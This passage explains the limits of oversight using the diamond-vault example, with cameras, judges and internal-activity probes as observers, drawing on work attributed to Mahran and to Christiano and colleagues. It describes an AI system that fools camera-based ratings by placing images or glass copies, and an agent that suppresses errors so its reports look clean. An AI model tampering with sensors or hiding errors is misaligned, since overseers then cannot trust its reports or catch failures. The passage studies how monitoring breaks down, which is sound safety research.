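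The diamond and the glass copy look the same on both cameras, and adding more cameras that show only appearance would not help. A scale would help if the copy weighed less than the diamond.

Being able to distinguish more cases does not always improve an estimate. Suppose camera 2 had been there first. Adding camera 1 would distinguish a theft hidden by an image from an open theft, which meets Mahran's condition. But the diamond is gone in both cases, so the estimate of its safety would stay the same. The disagreement between the cameras could still be useful as an example of tampering, like the inconsistent measurements that Roger and colleagues used to train a probe.

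The 90% estimate can also go out of date, as the estimate for clean reports did when the agent began to suppress errors. The AI system looks for plans that people rate highly, and with two cameras, putting an image in front of only one no longer gets a good rating. If the system used glass copies in all 30 failed cases, all 100 vaults would look right on both cameras, but only 70 would contain the diamond.

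Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are sensible but don't want to rely on them, partly because sensors might stop working against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also think it is dangerous if people have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI system.

The same condition applies to judges of written work. In one of Mahran's examples, a solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge that reads only the answer can sort them into ten groups. A second judge that reads only the reasoning can sort them into two, but together the judges can tell all 20 solutions apart. Adding a copy of the first judge instead would not distinguish any more solutions.

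A copy can still reduce random errors if developers average its verdicts with those of the original. Mahran's result does not cover this, because it assumes that an observer either always distinguishes two states or never does. Real cameras and judges often distinguish them only some of the time. A judge that can distinguish two solutions may still not know which is better.

A probe that reads the predictor's internal activity can serve as another observer. The predictor receives the plan, which may differ between the case with a real diamond and the case with a glass copy even when every camera shows the same picture. If the probe's output differs between the two cases, the predictor's internal activity must also differ. The predictor may still distinguish them when the output is the same, because the probe could be discarding the difference. A difference in output does not show which case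 is the theft, so someone would still have to open a few vaults to check.
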